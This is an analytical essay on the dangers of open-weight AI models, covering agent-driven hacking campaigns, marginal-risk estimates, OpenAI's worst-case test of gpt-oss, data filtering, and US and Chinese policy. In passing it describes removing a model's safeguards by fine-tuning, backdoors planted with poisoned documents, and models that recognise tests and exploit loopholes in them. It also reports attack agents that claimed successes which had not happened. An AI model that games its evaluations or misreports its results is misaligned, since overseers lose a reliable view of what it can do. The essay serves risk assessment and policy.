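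The best-documented campaign came from Vapor Panda, a spying group that the security company CrowdStrike links to China. The group attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries within 11 days, but CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at only nine, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). A human operator chose the targets and stepped in at important moments. In one case, the operator gave the AI agent old login data from a Greek government body, so the AI was not solely responsible for that break-in.

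Criminals also used ARTEX to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash but also ran Anthropic's Claude Code and xAI's Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. The attack therefore involved models from all three companies, though people might describe it simply as misuse of an open model.

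Some attackers needed very little skill. CrowdStrike's Eric Loui described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, and the agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Loui said many groups got good enough results from older models.

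The security company Check Point found that these agents could run large campaigns for a few hundred dollars but often failed and reported successes that had not happened, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*. AI mainly made familiar attacks faster and cheaper. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it saw attackers exploit were new, that the attacks were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

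### What remains unproven

The published accounts rarely establish whether attackers downloaded any weights. DeepSeek's models are also available through the company's own paid service and through other hosts, and ARTEX connects to such services. If the attackers used DeepSeek's own service, they would have had the same model even if the company had kept its weights secret, and DeepSeek could have cut them off. The ARTEX cases are therefore strong evidence that cheap models with weak safeguards help attackers, but weaker evidence that publishing weights does.

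The NCSC's annual report provides better evidence about weights. It found that Russian hackers had adapted and retrained open models for intelligence work, which saved them from building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. Adapting and retraining a model usually requires its weights. The article gives no number of attacks or victims.

Counts of ARTEX installations don't measure attacks. The research company Censys found 1,465 computers with ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, but only 155 of them also ran another tool that Censys classes as a threat. Some of the rest may belong to legitimate testers, and some attackers may have hidden their control panels.

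The FBI issued its warning in mid-November, just as a string of outages began to affect Microsoft, air traffic control and American banks. Stanton's *What is ARTEX?* (2026) reported that no evidence had linked those outages to ARTEX. Google's threat researchers also said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

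### Marginal risk

Even an attack that used downloaded weights might have happened without them. The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do. For example, an open model may accurately describe a dangerous virus, but if a web search finds the same facts, the release adds little risk.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model that is about as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, which anyone can already download.

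1. Identify the threat, including who would attack and how. Here it might be a small gang with little expertise that wants to steal records from medical clinics.
2. Estimate the risk without the new model. The gang can already use GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek. Suppose that in a realistic test it breaks into 20 of 100 clinics.
3. Examine existing defenses. Clinics that repair known weaknesses and watch their networks should stop most of these attacks, but many clinics do neither.
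4. Measure what the new model adds. If the gang now breaks into 21 clinics, the marginal risk is one clinic in 100, even though the model helped with all 21 attacks.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition. Clinics might use the new model to find their own weaknesses, but they would have to fix them before the gang arrived.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The gang might learn to use the model better, or someone might fine-tune it for attacks.

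The result of the fourth step depends on what the model is compared with. The model looks dangerous compared with a world with no AI, because it helps with 21 break-ins, but nearly harmless compared with GLM-5.3. A third option is to compare publishing the weights with offering the same model through a filtered service. That requires evidence about how often the filters fail, since a closed model isn't automatically safe.

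In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used such models to find flaws. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the tools, invest in using them, and not lose ground as models improved. Those assumptions look weaker now. The NCSC's David Chismon has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. By AISI's measurements, defenders have only 4 to 7 months before open models catch up with closed ones in hacking.

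Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be considerable and hard to defend against in their other example, fake sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had already used open image models to make vast numbers of these images. Older software could produce them too, but open models made it easy for people without editing skills to target a specific person, and many of the models run on a phone or laptop. Low marginal risk in one kind of misuse therefore doesn't mean that open models are safe in general.

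The framework's designers acknowledge its limits. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't settle by itself whether to publish a model. It also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and the paper leaves out the possibility of AI taking control from humans. Developers often don't get far enough to face these problems because, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

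### How small additions grow

A more basic problem is that every release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose regulators allow any open model that adds less than 10% to the danger of the best one already available. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that adds 5%, every release passes, but the increases compound and the danger ends up about 63% higher than at the start.

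Regulators could measure from a fixed starting point instead. If they allowed a total increase of 25%, the fourth release would bring the total to 22% and pass, but the fifth would bring it to 28% and fail. The fifth developer could fairly complain that its model added no more than the others had. Blocking that model might also achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing theirs.

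Measuring from a fixed starting point can also exaggerate the danger, because defenses improve. If better security cut the remaining danger by 3% after each release, ten releases would raise the danger by only about 20%. The increase would then depend on how fast clinics and companies fix their systems, which no test of a model can measure.

Marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that of models already available, is a sensible guide for a developer that can't influence anyone else's releases, but a poor one for a government that sets rules for all developers or a company whose release gives its rivals a reason to publish their own. If they relied on it, they would repeat the mistake of the bandits in Jonathan Glover's example, each of whom took one bean from every bowl and concluded that he had harmed nobody, although together they took all the food.

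Danger may also rise in jumps. Nine models might each fail at the last stage of an attack, and the tenth might complete it. The tenth would score only slightly higher on a test that gives credit for each stage, but it would be the first an attacker could use for the whole attack.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that testing whether a model refuses harmful requests isn't enough, because such tests cover the model as released, and a determined attacker will change it.

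The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. They produced a version of the model that refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's own best methods to train versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and did not publish those versions.

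The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It did much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four outside tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. The hacking version did worse than o3.

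OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Its internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level either, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well.

This was a much harder test than counting refusals, but it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers didn't give the rival open models the same extra training. However, they also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, assuming that attackers could get most of o3's abilities through jailbreaks. If o3's safeguards worked better than they assumed, an open model that nearly matched this version of o3 would give attackers more than the comparison suggests.

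The open-weight comparison also shows how additions can build up in practice. The three main rival models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, were all Chinese releases from earlier in 2025, and gpt-oss looked less dangerous beside them. Once published, gpt-oss could make the next model look less dangerous too.

OpenAI's reassurance applied to a model that was weaker than o3 at hacking. Closed models have since become much better at it. With their cyber safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every run they completed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. Real networks may have alert defenders, so this doesn't show that the models could break into any company. But if an open model were equally capable, its developer could not claim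 it was safe on the grounds that its hacking ability was well below a dangerous level.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Instead of training a model to refuse, developers can try to keep it from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* with several small language models trained from scratch.

Their filter first searched every training document for terms connected with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". The stricter version discarded any document with two or more of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training data. In the milder version, a second AI model read some of the flagged documents and restored those that looked harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

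The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. They remained resistant when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of text in 10,000 training steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Filtering has an important gap, because a model can still use a fact it never learned if somebody provides it, for instance through a search tool. A second type of safeguard helped with this, but none of the defenses held against an attacker who combined several methods. The models were also tiny, with 6.9 billion parameters to Kimi K3.1 Pro's roughly 400 times as many. The experiment can't rule out that a much larger model could work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

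OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It roughly halved the amount of training text from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The two results are compatible, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. They suggest that developers have to remove nearly all the dangerous material.

Hacking would probably be harder to filter out than biology. A model needs to understand software flaws to write secure code, so removing that knowledge would also make it worse at programming and at helping defenders.

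### Later work on safer open weights

By mid-2026 the leading open models still had little effective protection against use in hacking. In AISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro attempted nearly every task. V4-Pro refused a few at first, but the testers still completed their evaluation. AISI says no current approach guarantees safety and recommends combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access.

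Research since *Deep Ignorance* has done more to describe the remaining problems than to solve them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) draws on studies of how safeguards break down when users fine-tune a model, and of how merging a safe model with an unsafe one can make the merged model unsafe. Once the weights are public, the developer can't stop users from fine-tuning or merging the model.

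The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from November, concentrates on testing. It would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. An open model that surpassed them all would get the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. The framework also calls for new evaluations when circumstances change, because a model that adds little danger at release may become more dangerous once others fine-tune it.

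Testing before release matters more for open-weight models. If a closed model passes its tests by mistake, its developer can still correct the error. Once a model's weights are public, further tests could alert defenders to a new danger, but the developer couldn't remove the model from private computers. Testing before release is also becoming less reliable, because frontier models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and find loopholes in the tests.

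## Whether American open-weight models would replace Chinese ones

Someone can accept all these dangers and still want American developers to publish more weights. Supporters argue that people will download powerful models whatever American companies do, so it is better if those models are American. They expect demand for open models to continue, and they claim that many users would switch to an American model if a good one existed.

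In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration encouraged developers to make open models freely available for anyone in the world to adapt, and asked the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for Communist Party rhetoric and censorship, according to Politis' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος παρουσίασε το σχέδιο πολιτικής του για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* welcomed this but doubted that encouragement would be enough. It argued that American open models could compete with those of well-funded Chinese developers only if the government gave nonprofits at least $100 million, leading American companies saw a profit in openness, or the government forced them to release models.

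In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) warns that if the United States abandons open models, China may distribute "more dangerous models to every corner of the world". He doesn't think closed American models can fill the gap, because they often cost more and customers can't modify them or run them privately. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, focuses more on influence than on safety, arguing that "whoever supplies these models shapes what the world builds on top."

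### Who uses Chinese models

The Manhattan Institute collected figures from Hugging Face and from OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren 2026) gives a later OpenRouter figure for American users. *China Weighs Limits on the AI Models American Companies Love* (Huang and Li) reports usage at Vercel, an American startup that gives customers access to AI models through its platform.

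| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% Chinese, 36.5% American |
| Chinese open-weight models' tokens on OpenRouter | Late 2024 | 1.2% |
| Chinese open-weight models' tokens on OpenRouter | Peaks in 2025 | Nearly 30% |
| All Chinese developers' tokens on OpenRouter | April 2026 | More than 45% |
| Open-weight models' share of American requests on OpenRouter | August 2026 | 60%, mostly Chinese models |
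| DeepSeek's share of usage on Vercel | June 2026 | 23%, up from 1% in April |

None of these figures measures the whole market. A company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, or download it and never use it. OpenRouter's customers probably shop around more than most, which would make Chinese models look more popular than they are. But its figures leave out companies that run Chinese models on their own machines.

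A Chinese model's share of usage can also be larger than its share of spending. DeepSeek's share of usage on Vercel reached 23%, while its share of spending stayed in the low single digits. If its tokens cost a tenth as much as other models', 23% of usage would account for about 3% of spending. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones.

Many American companies use Chinese models for their simpler work. The delivery company DoorDash sent its most complex tasks to Anthropic's Fable and easier ones to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Harvey, which sells AI services to lawyers, split its work between American and Chinese models in a similar way. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer support, but it told CNBC that most of its AI came from American developers and that it ran the Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to Outlook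 India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

Other countries have used Chinese models in national projects. When Rakuten launched Japan's largest model in March 2026, its configuration files revealed that the company had built it on DeepSeek V3. The Japanese government had paid for part of the work. It also funded a model that the Japanese developer Abeja built on Qwen, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is also built on Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The Manhattan Institute counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, 2.6 times as many as from Meta's models.

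The forecast of continuing demand is therefore well supported. Whether users would switch to American open models depends on why they chose Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute thinks they chose them largely for their price, and cheap closed models could compete on price too. But Airbnb also told congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Licenses may matter too, since 81% of larger Chinese open models carry one of two very permissive licenses, compared with 29% of American ones.

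### What American developers have released

OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 were its first open-weight release in more than five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s AI Models To Be Available On Amazon’s AWS For First Time*. They did not stop Chinese models from gaining users on OpenRouter. This is only weak evidence that American models in general could not replace Chinese ones, because OpenAI made a single release while Chinese developers kept releasing stronger models. The Manhattan Institute thinks irregular American releases are a chief reason that developers choose Chinese models, since they cannot plan a product around a successor that may never come.

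Amazon's Ergo is a better test. It has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, which reduces its running costs. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Business Standard reports that, in Amazon's own tests, Ergo was the best American open-weight model on seven coding benchmarks. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI unit, said customers wanted an American open model because they were uncertain about the security, regulation and future availability of foreign ones, according to Anews.

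Amazon released Ergo only on December 1, so there are no useful figures yet on whether customers are switching to it. Amazon's cloud service still offers several Chinese models. If Ergo wins customers there, researchers should check which models those customers used before, because a company that switches from Claude rather than Qwen has not replaced a Chinese model.

Some American replacements may themselves be built on Chinese models. According to the Manhattan Institute, this is true of some of the largest American open releases of 2026. Fine-tuning can change how such a model behaves, but its users still have to worry about what the Chinese developer trained into the original.

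### Replacing a model and adding one

How much an ordinary user would gain by switching to an American model depends on the faults of the Chinese one. CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet, even if the subject was irrelevant to the task. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the American government. A company could use such code for months without noticing the flaws.

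These findings don't prove sabotage, since political training may have had unintended side effects. The Manhattan Institute says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret trigger switches on. But a backdoor would be hard to find, and research by Anthropic and Britain's AISI showed that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can create one.

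Censorship and dependence also affect ordinary users. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models, even when people ran the downloaded weights and asked in English. Companies depend on a model's developer mostly for later versions, because nobody can take back a copy they already have. An American model would ease worries about Beijing, but its developer could also stop publishing new versions.

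An American open model can be safer in at least one respect. In CAISI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 companies use a Chinese model, each with a 12% chance of a damaging hijacking in a year, compared with 1% for an American model. If half of them switch, the expected number of hijackings falls from 12 to 6.5, because each company that switches lowers its own risk whether or not the others do.

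Unlike companies, criminals want the model that is most useful for an attack and won't refuse, so the danger depends on the most dangerous model they can get, however few people use it. Even if 99 companies in 100 replaced GLM-5.3, a criminal could still download it. An American model with safeguards may also give criminals a better option. In the foreword to a November 2026 report, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China wrote that users can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's latest open model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The same will be true of American models unless their developers find safeguards that are harder to remove.

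The effect therefore depends on what kind of model an American developer publishes:

| American open-weight release | Ordinary users | Criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than Chinese models but less capable | Few switch | Keep using Chinese models |
| More capable, with removable safeguards | Many switch and benefit | Get a better tool |
| More capable at ordinary work, without dangerous abilities | Many switch and benefit | Keep using Chinese models |

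The last kind would be the best, and the hardest to build, because secure coding and hacking draw on much of the same knowledge. The Manhattan Institute concedes that a release would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to its maker's other products. It thinks models can meet all three conditions, but only within a narrow range.

Chinese developers may be moving toward the same kind of model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If these cuts work and an American developer makes no similar ones, criminals might prefer the American model. They would still have GLM-5.3 and other older models, so the newer Chinese releases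 would only stop the danger from growing.

American releases could still reduce crime indirectly. Hedlin hopes that American researchers will find ways to remove dangerous abilities and make safeguards hard to strip out, then share those methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This would work only if Chinese developers adopted the methods, and publishing them in a paper might achieve as much as releasing a new model. Defenders can also use open models, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused its requests.

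### Paying for American open models

Hedlin wants the federal government to make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet. Officials would publish standards for performance and safety, then pay American companies a fixed sum only after their open-weight models met them. The government would take no shares in the companies. Investors are reluctant to fund developers that give their weights away, and a guaranteed payment could change their minds.

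He suggests tens of billions of dollars, at least 100 times the minimum that ChinaTalk suggested giving to nonprofits in 2025. The House report may help explain why an American developer would need so much. According to the chairmen, state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses while charging prices that Americans struggle to match.

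The safety standard for funding would matter more than the amount of money. If officials paid for high test scores and treated a model's refusals as proof of safety, they could end up funding a more capable model whose safeguards criminals would remove in a week. They would do better to pay only for models that stayed safe after outside experts had tried to retrain them to remove their safeguards.

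Hedlin also proposes two cheaper measures. Federal agencies that need to customize AI could favor American open models when they buy, building on an Energy Department program that already promotes such models. Companies with closed models could also sell American open-weight developers distillation rights, which would let them legally train on the closed models' outputs. But anyone could download the resulting models, including the Chinese developers that American companies are trying to stop from copying their closed models.

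The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade instead of a subsidy. The leading companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, including against distillation. In return, a company that accepted this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, after each version passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around the releases, and competition among hosts would lower prices.

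The companies might not give up much for this protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing information about distillation by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. They might prefer this limited cooperation to gaining the protection by releasing models that compete with their own products. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a model on time.

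### Banning Chinese models or regulating their hosts

The House chairmen compare Chinese AI to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress heard warnings about the equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen think AI will be harder to remove, because people can rename a model and build it into other products without revealing where it came from.

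The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They did not ask for a ban on all private use. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, would also restrict new uses of Chinese models in sensitive systems but exempt models with independently tested safeguards.

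A wider ban could run into the First Amendment's protection of speech because anyone can already find the models online, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC. A coalition of 200 small technology companies argued in July 2026 that restrictions would weaken American startups without stopping the models from spreading, according to The Week's *AI*. A ban could protect a power company from a model with hidden flaws, but it would do very little to stop a ransomware gang abroad from using Chinese models.

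Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, thinks the debate is about the wrong thing because safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, Semafor reports. She is right about privacy, but a safe server doesn't correct insecure code or political bias in the weights, so its owner still has to check what the model produces. DoorDash told investigators that it treats everything its models produce as untrusted.

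Governments could regulate the companies that host models instead of the models themselves. In 2025 American officials considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Hosts can watch for attacks by their customers, so well-designed rules might also hinder some criminals, though not those who run models on their own hardware. But strict rules could scare off the big cloud companies. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that this would "drive startups to sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

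Of these policies, only restricting all highly capable open weights, including American ones, directly targets the best tools criminals can get. Amodei wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. If only the United States required them, these reviews could stop a dangerous American release but leave Chinese models available. Hedlin thinks the United States would have more credibility in seeking common rules if it had its own advanced open models to restrict, because China could otherwise treat the proposal as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. That may be true, but publishing dangerous models would be a harmful way to gain credibility in negotiations over them.

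### What Washington had decided by December 2026

The US government banned one Chinese developer's products from part of the federal government but left most private use alone. On July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, but it did not publish the order until October. The order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek, even if the model runs on an American server. It excludes military and intelligence purchases, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. Agencies can ask for exceptions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026).

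China's Commerce Ministry called the American measures discriminatory and an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed firms. The White House held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Listing a company wouldn't necessarily keep its models out of the United States. Z.ai is on the list, yet American cloud services offer its models.

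According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, The New York Times reported in July that officials preferred banning particular models to a blanket ban. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. OpenAI had publicly signed the industry letter against restricting open weights.

On August 4, White House officials told American companies that a new voluntary testing program would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open models and warned that regulation would strangle innovation. The exemption leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most, because anyone can get a copy once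 they are published. CAISI can still test them after publication, as it did GLM-5.2.

By mid-November, officials were discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. They wanted to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure would also produce better figures on who uses these models, though it could embarrass a company that runs Qwen safely as much as a careless one.

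Congress had investigated more than it had legislated. Members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025 to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, according to The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025). In November 2026 the two House chairmen were still asking the government to extend its restrictions beyond DeepSeek. Both are Republicans, and Democrats won majorities in the House and Senate that month, so neither will lead his committee when the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to put stricter chip controls in the year-end defense bill, but the new majority's plans for AI were still unclear.

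### Whether Beijing was limiting releases

Beijing was moving toward controlling open releases but had not stopped them. In July 2026, officials were discussing limits on foreign access and stricter reviews that could delay a model's release. The export controls proposed in October would treat installing a covered model on servers abroad as a technology export, but would not cover foreigners who use the model through an app or API.

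*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is allowing open releases to continue while making clear that it can stop them.

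The exemption for apps and APIs could make foreign customers more dependent on China. If Chinese developers offered only online services, a hospital that had relied on downloaded models might have to send its data to a Chinese company that could end its access at any time. An American open model would then be more valuable to the hospital.

The case for American releases assumes that equally capable Chinese weights will be available anyway. If other Chinese developers follow Alibaba and keep their best models closed, a powerful American release could be more valuable to criminals, because they would have no equally capable Chinese model to download. It might then be the most dangerous open model in the world.

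## When a lead makes AI safer, and when racing for it adds danger

A careful developer that joins a race can make the other developers less careful. They may shorten their tests to keep up, and the first developer may then shorten its own. The case for building first therefore holds only if its fourth and fifth premises are true, that a leader can turn its lead into safety and that competing for the lead adds less danger than the lead removes. Three Oxford researchers had modeled part of this problem mathematically by 2013.

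### A model in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

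A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number from 0 to a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal, so almost any of them can win by dropping its precautions. A large µ allows wider gaps, so a much more capable team can be careful and still win. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which none of them could do better by changing only its own safety level.

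Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. With n teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s times the team's enmity, e, so the team gains εse/µ. It also loses ε/n, because its AI is slightly more likely to fail in the races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). With two teams, full enmity and a µ of 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

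Teams that know more behave differently. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), so weak teams gamble. If every team knows every capability, the ablest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. In all three cases, a team chooses complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. When µ is 2, the chances of disaster are:

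| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a race more dangerous, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know how capable they and their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close.

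There are exceptions. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ (the importance of capability) of 6, the chance of disaster falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. And if capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams and both enmity and µ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if teams know everyone's capability and 78% if they know only their own.

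AI development today is closest to the last column of the table, because developers can test one another's released models within hours. In that column, a lead increases safety. Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, and therefore chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.3 to overtake the leader, which would make winning worth less than 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the second team has no reason to try. This supports Anthropic's view that a close race is more dangerous than a wide lead.

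The same formula is awkward for people who argue for a lead by stressing how terrible a rival's victory would be. Halving the enmity improves the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead. A developer that believes there is "no third option" between its own victory and tyranny has high enmity, and in this model it cuts its precautions further than one that could accept losing. Supporters of a lead can answer that the model counts only AI disasters. If an authoritarian victory would be about as bad as a disaster, high enmity is an accurate judgment, and some extra risk may be worth taking to prevent it.

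Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They also suggest favoring research in which cutting corners gains little. They admit that secrecy might help in some versions of the model but also makes trust harder to build.

Their model leaves out much of the case for building first. It treats all teams as equally careful by nature, so it can't show what happens when a careful developer beats a careless one. The followers learn nothing from the leader. Every team knows whether it has rivals, so the model leaves out cases like the German bomb, where better information might have eased the pressure to race. Safety also always slows a team down in the model, whereas Amodei thinks customers and recruits sometimes reward it. The model is good evidence that racing can make every developer more reckless, but its percentages aren't estimates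 for real companies.

### What happens when a careful developer joins

A hypothetical example shows how joining a race can reduce risk when one developer is more careful than the other. Suppose a careless developer working alone has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and only the first system finished matters. A careful developer then joins and has a 60% chance of finishing first. Both now hurry, so the careful developer's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless developer's chance rises to 40%. The total risk is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 40%, or 25%, which is lower than the original 30%.

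If competition is a little fiercer, so that the careful developer's risk is 20% and its rival's is 50%, the total risk is 32%. Joining then makes things worse, even though the careful developer is still far safer than its rival and more likely to win. Joining lowers the total risk only if the careful developer's chance of winning is above 40% in the milder race, or above two in three in the fiercer one.

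Nobody has measured how much competition raises these risks, but people inside the companies say the pressure is real. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that during each week a company waits, a rival can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

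The example also assumes that a system that comes second does no harm. If the careless developer finishes its system anyway, and the two failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is much higher:

| Leader's risk | Rival's risk | Total | Total if the leader removes four fifths of the rival's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | About 40% | About 20% |
| 15% | 40% | 49% | 22% |
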